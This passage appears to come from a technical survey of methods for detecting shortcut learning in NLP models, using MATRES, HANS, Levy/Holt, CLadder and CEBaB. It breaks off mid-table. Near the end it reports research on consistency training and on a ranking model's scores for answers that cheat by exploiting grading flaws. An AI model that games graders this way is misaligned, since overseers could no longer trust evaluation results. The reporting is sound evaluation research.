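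MATRES weakens this argument somewhat because it has the label *vague* for texts that leave the order open. When the text gives no clue, the correct answer is *vague*, however likely *after* may be. The argument still applies where a text favours one order without settling it and the annotators have chosen an order. This seems to happen often. When the developers of the syntax-guided system sorted 100 of its errors on temporal relations, they attributed 54 to complex or ambiguous contexts. Fang and colleagues also remark that the order of two grammatically linked events can be hard even for people to judge.

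To find out how much of a gap is unavoidable, an evaluator can give people the same conflicts and the same remaining examples. If people score 80 percent on the conflicts and 98 percent on the rest, a model with the same scores shows no extra weakness on the conflicts. If the model scores only 60 percent on the conflicts, unclear texts don't explain the 20 points between its score and theirs. At the low end, a model trained on the pattern alone gets close to zero on the conflicts. The comparison with people is only as reliable as their answers. In the story competition, one team found that language models agreed with the official labels more often than its own annotators did.

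A stricter test uses only conflict examples for which several people independently chose the recorded label. Their agreement makes a wrong label unlikely and shows that the text is clear enough to outweigh the pattern. When there are more than two labels, the evaluator can also check which wrong answer the model gave. If a MATRES pair has the majority relation *after* and the correct label *before*, a model that relies on the pattern should answer *after*. An answer of *vague* lowers the score on the conflict examples just as much, but it doesn't suggest that the model used the shortcut.

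## Testing whether the model really uses the pattern

A conflict gap is only a correlation across examples, because the conflict examples may be longer or less clear than the rest even after an evaluator has matched the labels and corrected the wrong ones. To test whether the pattern itself affects the model's answers, the evaluator has to change the pattern and keep everything else the same.

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate this with a classifier that reads medical records from several hospitals and predicts a diagnosis. Some hospitals see the illness more often and also have their own writing style, so the style predicts the diagnosis. The question is whether the prediction would change if a different hospital had written the record of a patient with the same diagnosis. In symbols, the effect is

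f(X(z′)) − f(X(z)),

where X(z) is the record as hospital z would have written it and f is the classifier's prediction. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. But an evaluator can run a classifier on both versions of a text, as long as someone can write the second version.

Editing single sentences comes closest to this comparison. Hand-built test sets give weaker evidence, tests on other datasets give weaker evidence still, and inspecting the model's internals gives the weakest.

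### Changing the label but not the pattern

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, usually changes that altered the correct label. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. One sentence from the MATRES dataset reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so she was picked before the progression. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. The verbs, their tenses and the order in which they appear stay the same, so a model that used only those patterns would give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

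For the doctor example, an evaluator could replace "However" with "Before that":

| Version | correct label | answer from the "see, sick" pattern | answer from the order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I went to see the doctor. However, I was more seriously sick." | before | after | before |
| "I went to see the doctor. Before that, I was more seriously sick." | after | after | before |

Each shortcut gets one version right. The original sentence alone would not have caught a model that relies on the order of mention.

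Gardner and colleagues therefore report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. They edited 239 MATRES examples into 401 new ones and tested CogCompTime 2.0, a system for working out the order of events. Its accuracy was 73.2 percent on the original test set and 63.3 percent on the edited examples, and its consistency was 40.6 percent. That consistency is better than it looks, because these two accuracies would have given about 35 percent if the system's mistakes had been unrelated to each other. A system that never changed its answer would have scored close to zero.

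A grammatical parser seems much more likely to have used a shortcut. It had to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, as in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". It got 64.7 percent of the original sentences and 46.0 percent of the edited ones right, but it got both versions right in only 17.3 percent of the pairs. If its mistakes on the two versions had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 30 percent. The parser therefore got exactly one version right in about 76 percent of the pairs, as we would expect if it usually ignored the end of the sentence and chose by the earlier words, such as "demanded talks with".

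Edited sentences can also be harder in themselves. On four of the other datasets, people who hadn't written the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. There was no such comparison for MATRES, so harder sentences could explain some of the system's 9.9-point drop.

A contrast set tests whether a model responds to the words that decide the answer. A model that fails may be following a pattern, or it may not understand a phrase such as "Before that". On MATRES, the system got 60.0 percent of the examples right when the edit changed a time word such as "once", and 66.5 percent when the edit changed the order of mention. A good result is also limited evidence, because a few edits can't cover everything that might change the label. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "only negative predictive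 power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but can't rule one out.

### Changing the pattern but not the label

An invariance test instead changes something that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for writing many such tests. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) lists invariance tests as one of CheckList's three types of test, along with simple checks of a single ability and tests where the prediction should change in a known direction.

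In the doctor example, an evaluator could replace "see" with "visit". The correct label is still *before*, but the verb pair changes from "see, sick" to "visit, sick". Suppose the model's probability for *after* then falls from 70 percent to 45 percent. This drop suggests that the words "see, sick" had pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

If the probability doesn't drop, the model may still be using the pattern. It may have learned that people usually fall sick before any kind of medical visit, so "visit" would trigger the same shortcut. To remove this broader pattern, the evaluator would need a verb for something that happens about as often before people fall sick as after, and such a verb would probably change the story.

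A drop can also have other causes. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose UNMASK system removes patterns by rewriting text, acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of the input fixed. "Visit" is a less common word than "see", and any unusual wording might make a model less certain. An evaluator can check this by making a similar edit that leaves the pattern alone, such as changing "seriously" to "severely", and subtracting its effect:

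effect of the pattern = Δp(pattern edit) − Δp(control edit).

If the control edit lowers the probability of *after* by 5 points, subtracting those from the 25 leaves a difference of 20 points. A single sentence is weak evidence, so the evaluator should average this difference over many sentences.

The evaluator should also choose the edits before seeing how the model responds. Searching for a rewording that makes the model fail produces an adversarial example. Almost any model has some of these, so finding one doesn't show that the model relies on a particular pattern.

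### Why events are harder to swap than names

Fang and colleagues select existing examples because replacing a verb can change the meaning of the whole text, and often how the next sentence relates to it. Replacing "see" with "play" in the doctor example makes it about an actor, and it is no longer clear what "more seriously" refers to. A model that changes its answer may therefore be responding correctly to the new meaning.

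Changing a name, such as Yaccarino's in the Twitter example, usually affects the rest of the text less. The new name should be of the same type, since replacing a person's name with a company's could make the sentence absurd.

Verbs are easier to swap when the text explicitly states the order of events. "Police arrested the man after he killed a guard" can become "Police arrested the man after he met a guard", and the arrest still comes second. But a shortcut would help a model little here, because "after" already gives the order. When a model must infer the order from the events themselves, changing a verb also changes the evidence for that order.

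Selecting existing examples avoids this problem, because the sentences are natural and their labels refer to the text as written. But the evaluator has no second version of each sentence for comparison, so the groups still differ in other ways. A sensible compromise is to select conflict examples by their bias scores and then edit those where a careful reader can confirm that the edit hasn't changed the order.

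### HANS: holding the pattern constant

If existing sentences are hard to edit, an evaluator can write new ones in which the pattern is always present but the label varies. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for NLI with HANS, where the hypothesis always reuses the premise's words. Word overlap is the broadest of the three shortcuts they designed it to detect:

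| Shortcut: answer *entailment* if the hypothesis is | premise | hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

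The second shortcut is a special case of the first, and the third is a special case of the second. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each one works in the MultiNLI training data. The last column gives the bias score for *entailment*.

| Shortcut | examples that support it | examples that contradict it | bias score, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89 |
| subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95 |
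| constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95 |

About a third of all examples are labeled *entailment*, so these are strong skews. The 261 exceptions do less to correct the shortcut than you would expect from their number, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the first. Tu and colleagues later counted 727 exceptions, which is still very few for a dataset of this size.

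The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of HANS's 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly be either the subject or the object of the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. Each verb also occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant grammatical constructions. A model that follows the shortcuts would score 100 percent on the examples labelled *entailment* and zero on the others.

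The four models they tested in 2019, including BERT, came close to this. The models got almost all the entailment examples right, but in most cases they got less than 10 percent of the others right, where guessing would give 50 percent. BERT scored 39 percent on examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor", but zero when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object.

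HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent accuracy on HANS, compared with 92 percent on MultiNLI in another study. Three linguists averaged 97 percent on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75 percent) or not (77 percent), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why almost all the models' errors were on examples where it didn't follow.

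Recent results for the same kind of model are similar. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, BERT-base scored 52.4 percent on HANS and RoBERTa-base scored 74.5 percent. If both got nearly all the entailment examples right, BERT got only about 5 percent of the non-entailment examples right and RoBERTa about half. Tu and colleagues had measured 62.5 percent for BERT-base, so training details can change the score by ten points. Both models are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how the largest language models would perform.

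There is weaker evidence from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that this model did best on the NLI datasets where the premise and hypothesis shared the most wording. This is a correlation across whole datasets, and shared wording may not be the cause, because models also tended to do worse on longer sentences.

A good score on HANS can be misleading too. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of their models did very well on HANS. They then left some types of example out of the added data and tested the models on those types. BERT got every passive example wrong when the premise entailed the hypothesis, probably because all the passive examples in the added data had the opposite label. It seems to have learned a new shortcut, that passive premises never entail the hypothesis. Templates make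 test sentences easy to control, but a model can learn the templates.

### Testing on another dataset

Testing a model on a dataset from a different source is easier than writing new sentences, but it changes many things at once. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual model, to detect fake news in Urdu and English and sarcasm in English, then tested each model on a second dataset for the same task.

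| Trained on | Tested on | accuracy on held-out data from the first dataset, percent | accuracy on the second dataset, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 92.9 | 50.1 |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 95.3 | 77.3 |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT (English news) | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| ISOT | WELFake | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | TweetEval Irony (tweets) | 78.7 | 64.0 |

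Haroon's result for training on tweets and testing on forum posts is unusable because Haroon reports a collapse in one place but says elsewhere that a technical error prevented the test.

Haroon attributes the failure in the first row to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, while in Notri-Fact both kinds average 160 to 170. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles fake, as it would if it had learned that long articles are fake. In the reverse test, a model trained on Notri-Fact still classified 77.3 percent of the Ax-to-Grind articles correctly, which makes it less likely that the two datasets simply define fake news differently.

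He also reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for the first row and argues that only a single non-semantic rule could produce such a low score. That figure can't be right, because a model that labels nearly every article in a balanced dataset as fake has an F1 of about 0.67 for fake articles and nearly zero for real ones, which average about 0.34. The published 0.005 matches the F1 for real articles alone. The model did give nearly every article the same label, but we can't tell why from the score.

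Length is a less convincing explanation for the English results. WELFake's fake articles are about 1.3 times as long as its real ones, and Haroon suggests that this contributed to the collapse. But the model read only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article, and WELFake articles average 1,127 tokens, so most would have been cut to the same length. Sarcasm Corpus V2 has about the same length ratio, yet Haroon treats it as balanced. His other explanation, that models learned to recognise publishers, is more plausible for ISOT, where all the real articles come from Reuters.

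### Removing the pattern and retraining

An ablation removes a suspected cause and measures what changes. Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words, then retrained and retested the model. Its F1 score fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model didn't need the full difference in length to do well on this dataset.

The cut didn't completely remove the difference in length. Real articles average 35 words, so many would still be shorter than the shortened fake ones. More importantly, Haroon tested the retrained model only on Ax-to-Grind. If length caused the failure on Notri-Fact, a model trained on shortened articles should do much better on shortened Notri-Fact articles.

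His two results can both be true. Half the Ax-to-Grind articles have 39 tokens or fewer, and only a tenth have more than 193. Most fake articles must therefore be fairly short, so the model has to use their content to recognise them. But the few long articles in its training data were probably almost all fake, which could lead it to label any long article fake. This shortcut would add little to its score on Ax-to-Grind but would ruin its performance on a dataset of long articles.

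A simpler test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles without changing the trained model. If the model then classified many of them as real, length would be a likely cause, although shortening an article also removes some of its content.

### Looking inside the model

Attribution methods, such as the integrated gradients that Du and colleagues applied to BERT, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. In Feder and colleagues' hospital example, an analysis shows that the classifier gives significant weight to formatting markers. This is a strong clue that it uses a shortcut, because formatting should have nothing to do with a diagnosis.

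Attribution is less useful for event order. A model has to use the words "see" and "sick" to know which events the question is about, so they should have high attribution scores even when the model reads the sentence correctly. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model read the sentence or guessed from the events' usual order. Some researchers compare attributions across datasets to separate shortcuts from useful cues. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this fails if every dataset contains the same shortcut, which is likely when annotators were given similar instructions.

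Probing tests whether a model's internal representation contains a piece of information. An evaluator trains a small classifier to predict, for example, a verb's tense from the numbers the model computes for that verb. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains the information, but the model may not use it to answer.

BERT's results on HANS illustrate the difference between having information and using it. An earlier study found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. After training on MultiNLI, it still scored 0% on the subject-object swaps in HANS. McCoy and colleagues think that this training is unlikely to have erased the information, and that it didn't teach the model to apply it to entailment.

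A stronger version of probing removes the information and checks whether the model's answers change. Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns in the data and used a method called LEACE to erase them from BERT's representations, which lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. BERT may have depended heavily on those patterns, but LEACE may also have erased information that BERT needed for the real task, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

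### Combining the results

The conflict gap and the invariance test are most useful together, because the gap measures how accuracy differs between groups of examples and the test measures how the pattern affects individual answers. In the table, "sensitive" means that editing the pattern without changing the correct answer shifts the model's predictions toward or away from the pattern's usual label more than control edits do.

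| Conflict gap | Invariance test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| clear gap | sensitive | The model probably uses the pattern, and this probably causes some of its errors on conflict examples. Wrong labels or harder texts may account for part of the gap. |
| clear gap | insensitive | The gap probably has another cause, such as a different mix of labels or a related pattern. The edits may also have been too few or may have left a broader version of the pattern in place. |
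| no clear gap | sensitive | The pattern influences the model, but the rest of the text usually outweighs it, or the conflict subset is too small or too weak to show the errors. |
| no clear gap | insensitive | There is no evidence that the model uses this pattern. It may still use one that nobody has tested, especially if it also fails on contrast sets. |

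## Finding conflicts when the training data cannot be counted

To compute a bias score, an evaluator must be able to count patterns in the training data. The text used to train a large language model is usually secret, and even a public collection can be too large to search for every pattern. An evaluator can instead count the training examples that come with the test dataset, but this helps only if the model learned from them. Fang and colleagues, for instance, had not trained GPT-3.5 on MATRES or TORQUE.

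An evaluator who cannot count the training data has three substitutes. The first is to count patterns in a public corpus and assume that they were about as common in the model's training text. The second is to ask the model a question without its context, which shows which answer it favors when the context is missing. The third is to train a model on data with a planted correlation, whose counts the evaluator knows exactly.

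A public corpus works best for patterns that hold in most writing, such as "run" being more common than "sprint". It is less likely to contain the habits of one group of annotators. Some habits recur, though, such as the cues Proebsting and Poliak found in NLI data from both crowd workers and language models.

### Two cues that need no training counts

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) used the first two substitutes on the NLI dataset Levy/Holt. Each premise and its hypothesis consist of one verb phrase each and the same two names or nouns. They kept the pairs where entailment holds in only one direction. For example, buying a company entails owning it, but owning it doesn't entail having bought it.

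The first cue is whether the model labels the hypothesis true on its own. McKenna and colleagues gave each model the hypothesis without the premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they called the hypothesis attested, assuming that the fact had appeared in the model's training text. But a model can also answer "true" because a sentence sounds plausible, so an "attested" hypothesis may not have appeared there.

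A model that relies on this cue answers *entailment* whenever the hypothesis is true, whatever the premise. Their own examples show when this works:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis true on its own | Correct label | Cue and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | yes | entailment | agree |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | yes | no entailment | conflict |
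| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | no | no entailment | agree |
| Apple bought Samsung | Apple owns Samsung | no | entailment | conflict |

The second cue is whether the premise's verb phrase is rarer than the hypothesis's. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "consists chiefly of" is the rarer phrase. Specific terms tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a more general one, so the rule "answer *entailment* if the premise's verb phrase is rarer" is often right.

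McKenna and colleagues took the frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books, averaged over 1950 to 2019. They removed the names and reduced verbs to their basic forms before looking them up. They set aside the third of the examples with the smallest differences in frequency, because the counts are too rough to rank phrases that are about equally common.

### Random premises

To find out whether the models used the first cue, McKenna and colleagues replaced each premise's verb phrase with a random one that fitted the same kinds of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", and the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The new premise almost never entails the hypothesis, so *entailment* is now nearly always wrong. They then calculated

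P(answers *entailment* | hypothesis judged true) / P(answers *entailment* | hypothesis not judged true).

A model that used only the premise would have a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Telling the models to ignore what they already knew made little difference. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the effect can't depend on later training to follow instructions.

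McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6 percent of them did entail the hypothesis. If these accidental entailments were twice as common among the true hypotheses, even a perfect reader could have a ratio of 2. But they probably don't explain the whole effect. The researchers also replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", which leaves the verb phrases and any accidental entailments unchanged. The models then gave fewer wrong *entailment* answers overall, so the names must have caused some of them.

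The placeholders also isolate the frequency cue, because a model can't recall facts about "location X". With random premises and placeholders, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer *entailment* when the premise was rarer than the hypothesis as when the premise was more common. With the original names, the difference was smaller.

### Scores on the conflict subsets

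McKenna and colleagues then returned to the original premises and split the examples by whether each cue agreed with the correct label. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The area summarises precision and recall over every cutoff for answering *entailment*.

| Levy/Holt | original names, agree | original names, conflict | gap | placeholders, agree | placeholders, conflict | gap |
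|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hypothesis judged true* | | | | | | |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 57.4 | 52.1 | 34.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 67.1 | 18.8 | 48.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 47.6 | 58.1 | 46.6 | 11.5 |
| *premise rarer than hypothesis* | | | | | | |
| LLaMA-65B | 42.1 | 32.3 | 9.8 | 55.3 | 34.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 10.3 | 50.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 |
| PaLM-540B | 63.3 | 53.0 | 10.3 | 59.9 | 47.3 | 12.6 |

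With the original names, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing on examples where the truth of the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. Hiding the names raised every model's score on these examples and lowered it on the others.

But hiding the names removed only part of the gap. If the placeholder columns use the same split as the others, as they seem to, about two thirds of the gap remained for GPT-3.5, and between a quarter and a third for LLaMA and PaLM. Remembered facts about particular names can't explain the remaining gap. The conflict examples may contain harder verb phrases, or the models may rate some statements as plausible whoever they are about.

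The frequency gaps are smaller, and they widened when the names were hidden, perhaps because the models had little left to use except the verb phrases. Google's book counts are also only a rough proxy for word frequencies in the models' training text. Errors in the counts put some examples in the wrong group, which would normally make the gap look smaller than it is.

RTE-1, an older and more varied NLI dataset, gave less uniform results. The gap for true hypotheses was 24.7 points for LLaMA and 37.1 for GPT-3.5, but only 3.7 for PaLM. With placeholders, LLaMA's gap widened slightly to 28.8 points, and PaLM did 6.3 points better on the conflicts than on the rest. The three models can't be ranked by these gaps, because each model's own judgments determine which examples are its conflicts.

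In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with other real ones of the same type. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds when "India" is replaced with "Helsinki" and "rice" with "Granny Smith apples". The table shows each model's recall for *entailment*.

| Recall, percent | original names | placeholders | rare names | common names |
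|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 |

Precision stayed within 7 points of its original value, so the main change was that the models answered *entailment* less often. All three did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names work like an index to what a model has memorised, and that seeing a name often in training makes it harder for the model to reason about that name in a new sentence. A simpler explanation is that a model has learned enough about Helsinki to treat the claim that it exports Granny Smiths as unlikely, but has learned too little about an obscure town to judge the same claim. Under both explanations, what the model has learned about the conclusion affects its answer about whether the conclusion follows from the premise.

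### Newer models

LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B date from 2022 and early 2023, so their scores are out of date. The most direct follow-up is *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, on the frequency cue. In it, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) split Levy/Holt in a similar way, using a different source of word frequencies. They tested four models before and after training them on entailment graphs, a set of inferences that are logically valid but contradict known facts.

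| Score (area under the curve) | before training, agree | before training, conflict | after training, agree | after training, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The gaps grew from 8–14 points to 16–25 points. Almost all of the increase came from better scores on examples where the cue agrees with the label, while scores on the conflict examples hardly changed. The extra training seems to have taught the models little that helps when the cue is wrong. The reason is that in the entailment examples used for this training, the hypothesis's verbs are on average almost six times as frequent as the premise's, while in MultiNLI the difference is only 5 percent.

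Cheng and colleagues also show that the cue is partly legitimate. In WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, general verbs such as "talk" are on average about three times as frequent as specific ones such as "whisper", and whispering to someone entails talking to them. The cue fails when the specific word is more common. "The dog ate the pill" entails "The dog ingested the pill", although "ate" is far more common than "ingested". So even a model that uses frequency only when it is unsure of the meaning would have a gap.

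Studies from 2026 cover the other cue less directly. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion follows from them, whether or not they are true. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language models tend to call an argument valid when its content is believable and invalid when it clashes with common sense. Reasoning step by step doesn't reliably help. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model worked through an invalid argument with the conclusion "No birds are cows" and still called it valid. The paper reports that this happened consistently when believability and validity conflicted.

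*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models change an answer when they receive new evidence. When the evidence should have changed its answer from *yes* to *no*, GPT-5.1 was right 3.5 percent of the time, 93.5 points below its accuracy on evidence that fitted its answer. The gap was 8.2 points for Gemma-4-12B, a much smaller model, so a recent and capable model can still have a large gap. Unlike in McKenna and colleagues' test, the earlier answer comes from the conversation as well as from memory. A general preference for *yes* would also lower accuracy on these conflicts.

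### Answers without the necessary context

Researchers can also leave out the context to test a dataset that a model may have seen in training. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* with CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables affect which others, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. CLadder's creators released 41,748 of these questions in 2023, and copies have spread widely.

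Many CLadder questions have a simple shortcut. If recovery is more common with the treatment than without it, the shortcut gives *yes* to a question about an increase and *no* to one about a decrease. This comparison doesn't account for the possibility that healthier people were more likely to take the treatment, which is why the question includes a description of the causes. For two of the ten question types, the two probabilities being compared and the wording of the question predict nearly every answer. Over all types, a simple classifier that used only surface features of the text was right 87 percent of the time.

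Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and deleted the background and the description of the causes from them. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points of accuracy. They then tested whether exposure to CLadder could produce scores as high as those of current models by training four open models that had probably not seen its data. These models scored between 52 and 64 percent before training, over 80 percent after 2,000 examples and over 94 percent after 16,000.

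They think leading models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from public copies, though nobody outside the companies can check. They also report that models that score high on CLadder do no better than guessing on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions.

As with partial-input models in NLI, the small loss shows that CLadder rarely requires the deleted text, but not that the models ignore it when it is present. Without the causal description, a careful reader can still compare the two probabilities, and on this dataset that guess is usually right. To distinguish a careful reader from a model that always makes this comparison, an evaluator needs questions where the comparison gives the wrong answer. CLadder has hardly any such questions for the two question types where the comparison almost always works, so the evaluator would have to write them.

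### Planting a correlation

If evaluators can train the model themselves, they can choose the counts. Africa and Mani (2026) did this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, starting with a dataset of restaurant reviews called CEBaB. It contains 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and many edited versions of them, 15,089 texts in all (*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, 2022). Five crowd workers rated each text, and others marked what it said about ambiance, food, noise and service.

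Africa and Mani kept only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't. This left 4,038 examples, and they used half of them to create the shortcut. In the earlier model of a collector who discards unexpected examples, this corresponds to r = 1, so the bias score of *positive* for a mention of ambiance is 100 percent and the training data contains no exceptions. The test set has 4,279 counterexamples, in which the relationship is reversed. They measured the share of these on which the model follows the planted pattern, for instance by giving a high rating to a complaint that mentions ambiance.

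With so many counterexamples, the margin of error would be at most 1.5 points if they were independent. Many are probably edits of the same review, so the true margin is wider.

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts, would remove such faults. The main group of methods had no systematic effect on the planted shortcut, which weakened in 50 percent of 173 runs. Two other methods had larger average effects, a rise of 9.5 points and a fall of 13.2, but neither was statistically significant. These results might be expected, since a model that gives every review mentioning ambiance a high rating is already consistent. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that a model isn't using a shortcut.

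The measure alone can't separate the shortcut from ordinary misreading, because a model that misses the sarcasm in a complaint makes the same error. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran an earlier version of the experiment with a useful control. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews that were always rated 3 or 4 out of 4 if they mentioned ambiance and 0, 1 or 2 if they didn't, and another copy on reviews without this link. The difference in the two copies' performance on test reviews with the link reversed measures the damage done by the planted correlation.

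Wichers and colleagues then instructed the model in the training prompts to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance, and left this instruction out at test time. The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse, so the errors depended on ambiance in particular.

Each prompt also listed the review's topics as tags, which made the pattern unusually easy for the model to find. In a second version, Wichers and colleagues used food as the planted topic and left out the tags, and the instruction still helped.

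A planted correlation can also be weaker. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) sampled CEBaB so that mentions of food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. If half the reviews mentioned food and half were positive, the bias score would be (1 + 0.72)/2, or 86 percent, which is closer than 100 percent to the skews in natural data. A language model can also label topics in place of human annotators. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) had GPT-3.5 label each text's topics twice and kept only the labels that matched.

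These experiments show what a model can learn from skewed data, but not which shortcuts a released model already has, because its developers trained it on data with different skews. They are more useful for checking a method of finding shortcuts, since a test that misses a planted shortcut will probably miss natural ones too.

### Examples in the prompt and answers under judgment

An evaluator can always count the labelled examples in a prompt, whatever the model was trained on. A prompt might contain eight restaurant reviews, with all four positive ones mentioning ambiance and none of the negative ones doing so. A second prompt could spread the mentions evenly. The evaluator then gives the same model the same complaint about ambiance after each prompt and calculates

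p(positive | skewed prompt) − p(positive | balanced prompt).

A positive average difference over many sets of examples suggests that the model learned the shortcut from the prompt. One set isn't enough, because the two prompts differ in more than their mentions of ambiance.

Any test that uses prompted examples may also have this weakness. McKenna and colleagues put four worked examples before every question, because without them the models did little better than guess. If the hypotheses in the *entailment* examples also happened to be true, the prompt itself would have encouraged the models to use truth as a cue. Four examples, one for each row of the Google and Apple table, are enough to prevent this.

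Models that judge answers usually compare two answers to a question, so they need a different pattern, such as one answer being longer or having more headings and lists. If the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, a judge that always chooses the longer answer scores 70 percent overall but zero on the other 300 pairs, which are the conflict subset.

The labels are a bigger problem here than in NLI, because the people who chose the better answers may have preferred length themselves, which would hide the judge's mistakes. Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem. The evaluator can pair a short correct solution to an arithmetic problem with a long wrong one, then shorten the wrong one and see whether the judge's choice changes. Some datasets contain no conflicts. In RewardBench2's safety section, for example, a judge that favours every refusal to give out personal information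 would look perfect.

Whether a judge favours long or short answers depends on how it produces its score. One method that Africa and Mani tested uses a model's own confidence to choose among three of its answers. Adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens would favour short answers, because each extra token makes the total more negative. At an average of −0.5 per token, an answer of 20 tokens scores −10 and one of 100 tokens scores −50. They used the average per token instead, which removes this penalty, though the score may still depend on length.

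They also checked whether a separate ranking model gave higher scores to answers that cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading. They divided answers from a 70-billion-parameter model into ten groups by ranking score. The share of cheating answers ranged only from 47 to 56 percent across the groups, so the scores barely distinguished cheating answers from the rest. An evaluator could run the same check on length, using answers of equal quality.

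### Flashbacks and the order of mention

A model could learn the order-of-mention pattern from almost any large collection of text. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote and labelled 360 stories and other passages and tested current models on them. In 23.9 percent of the pairs where one event happens before the other, the passage tells the later event first.

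Each model received a passage with a numbered list of its events and had to choose one of 13 relations for every pair of events. The list often, but not always, followed the order of the text. Sakhawat and colleagues scored each pair in list order, so the correct answer was always the relation of the event listed first to the one listed second. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right on the pairs it answered.

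| Event listed first | Event narrated first | Correct label | Accuracy, percent |
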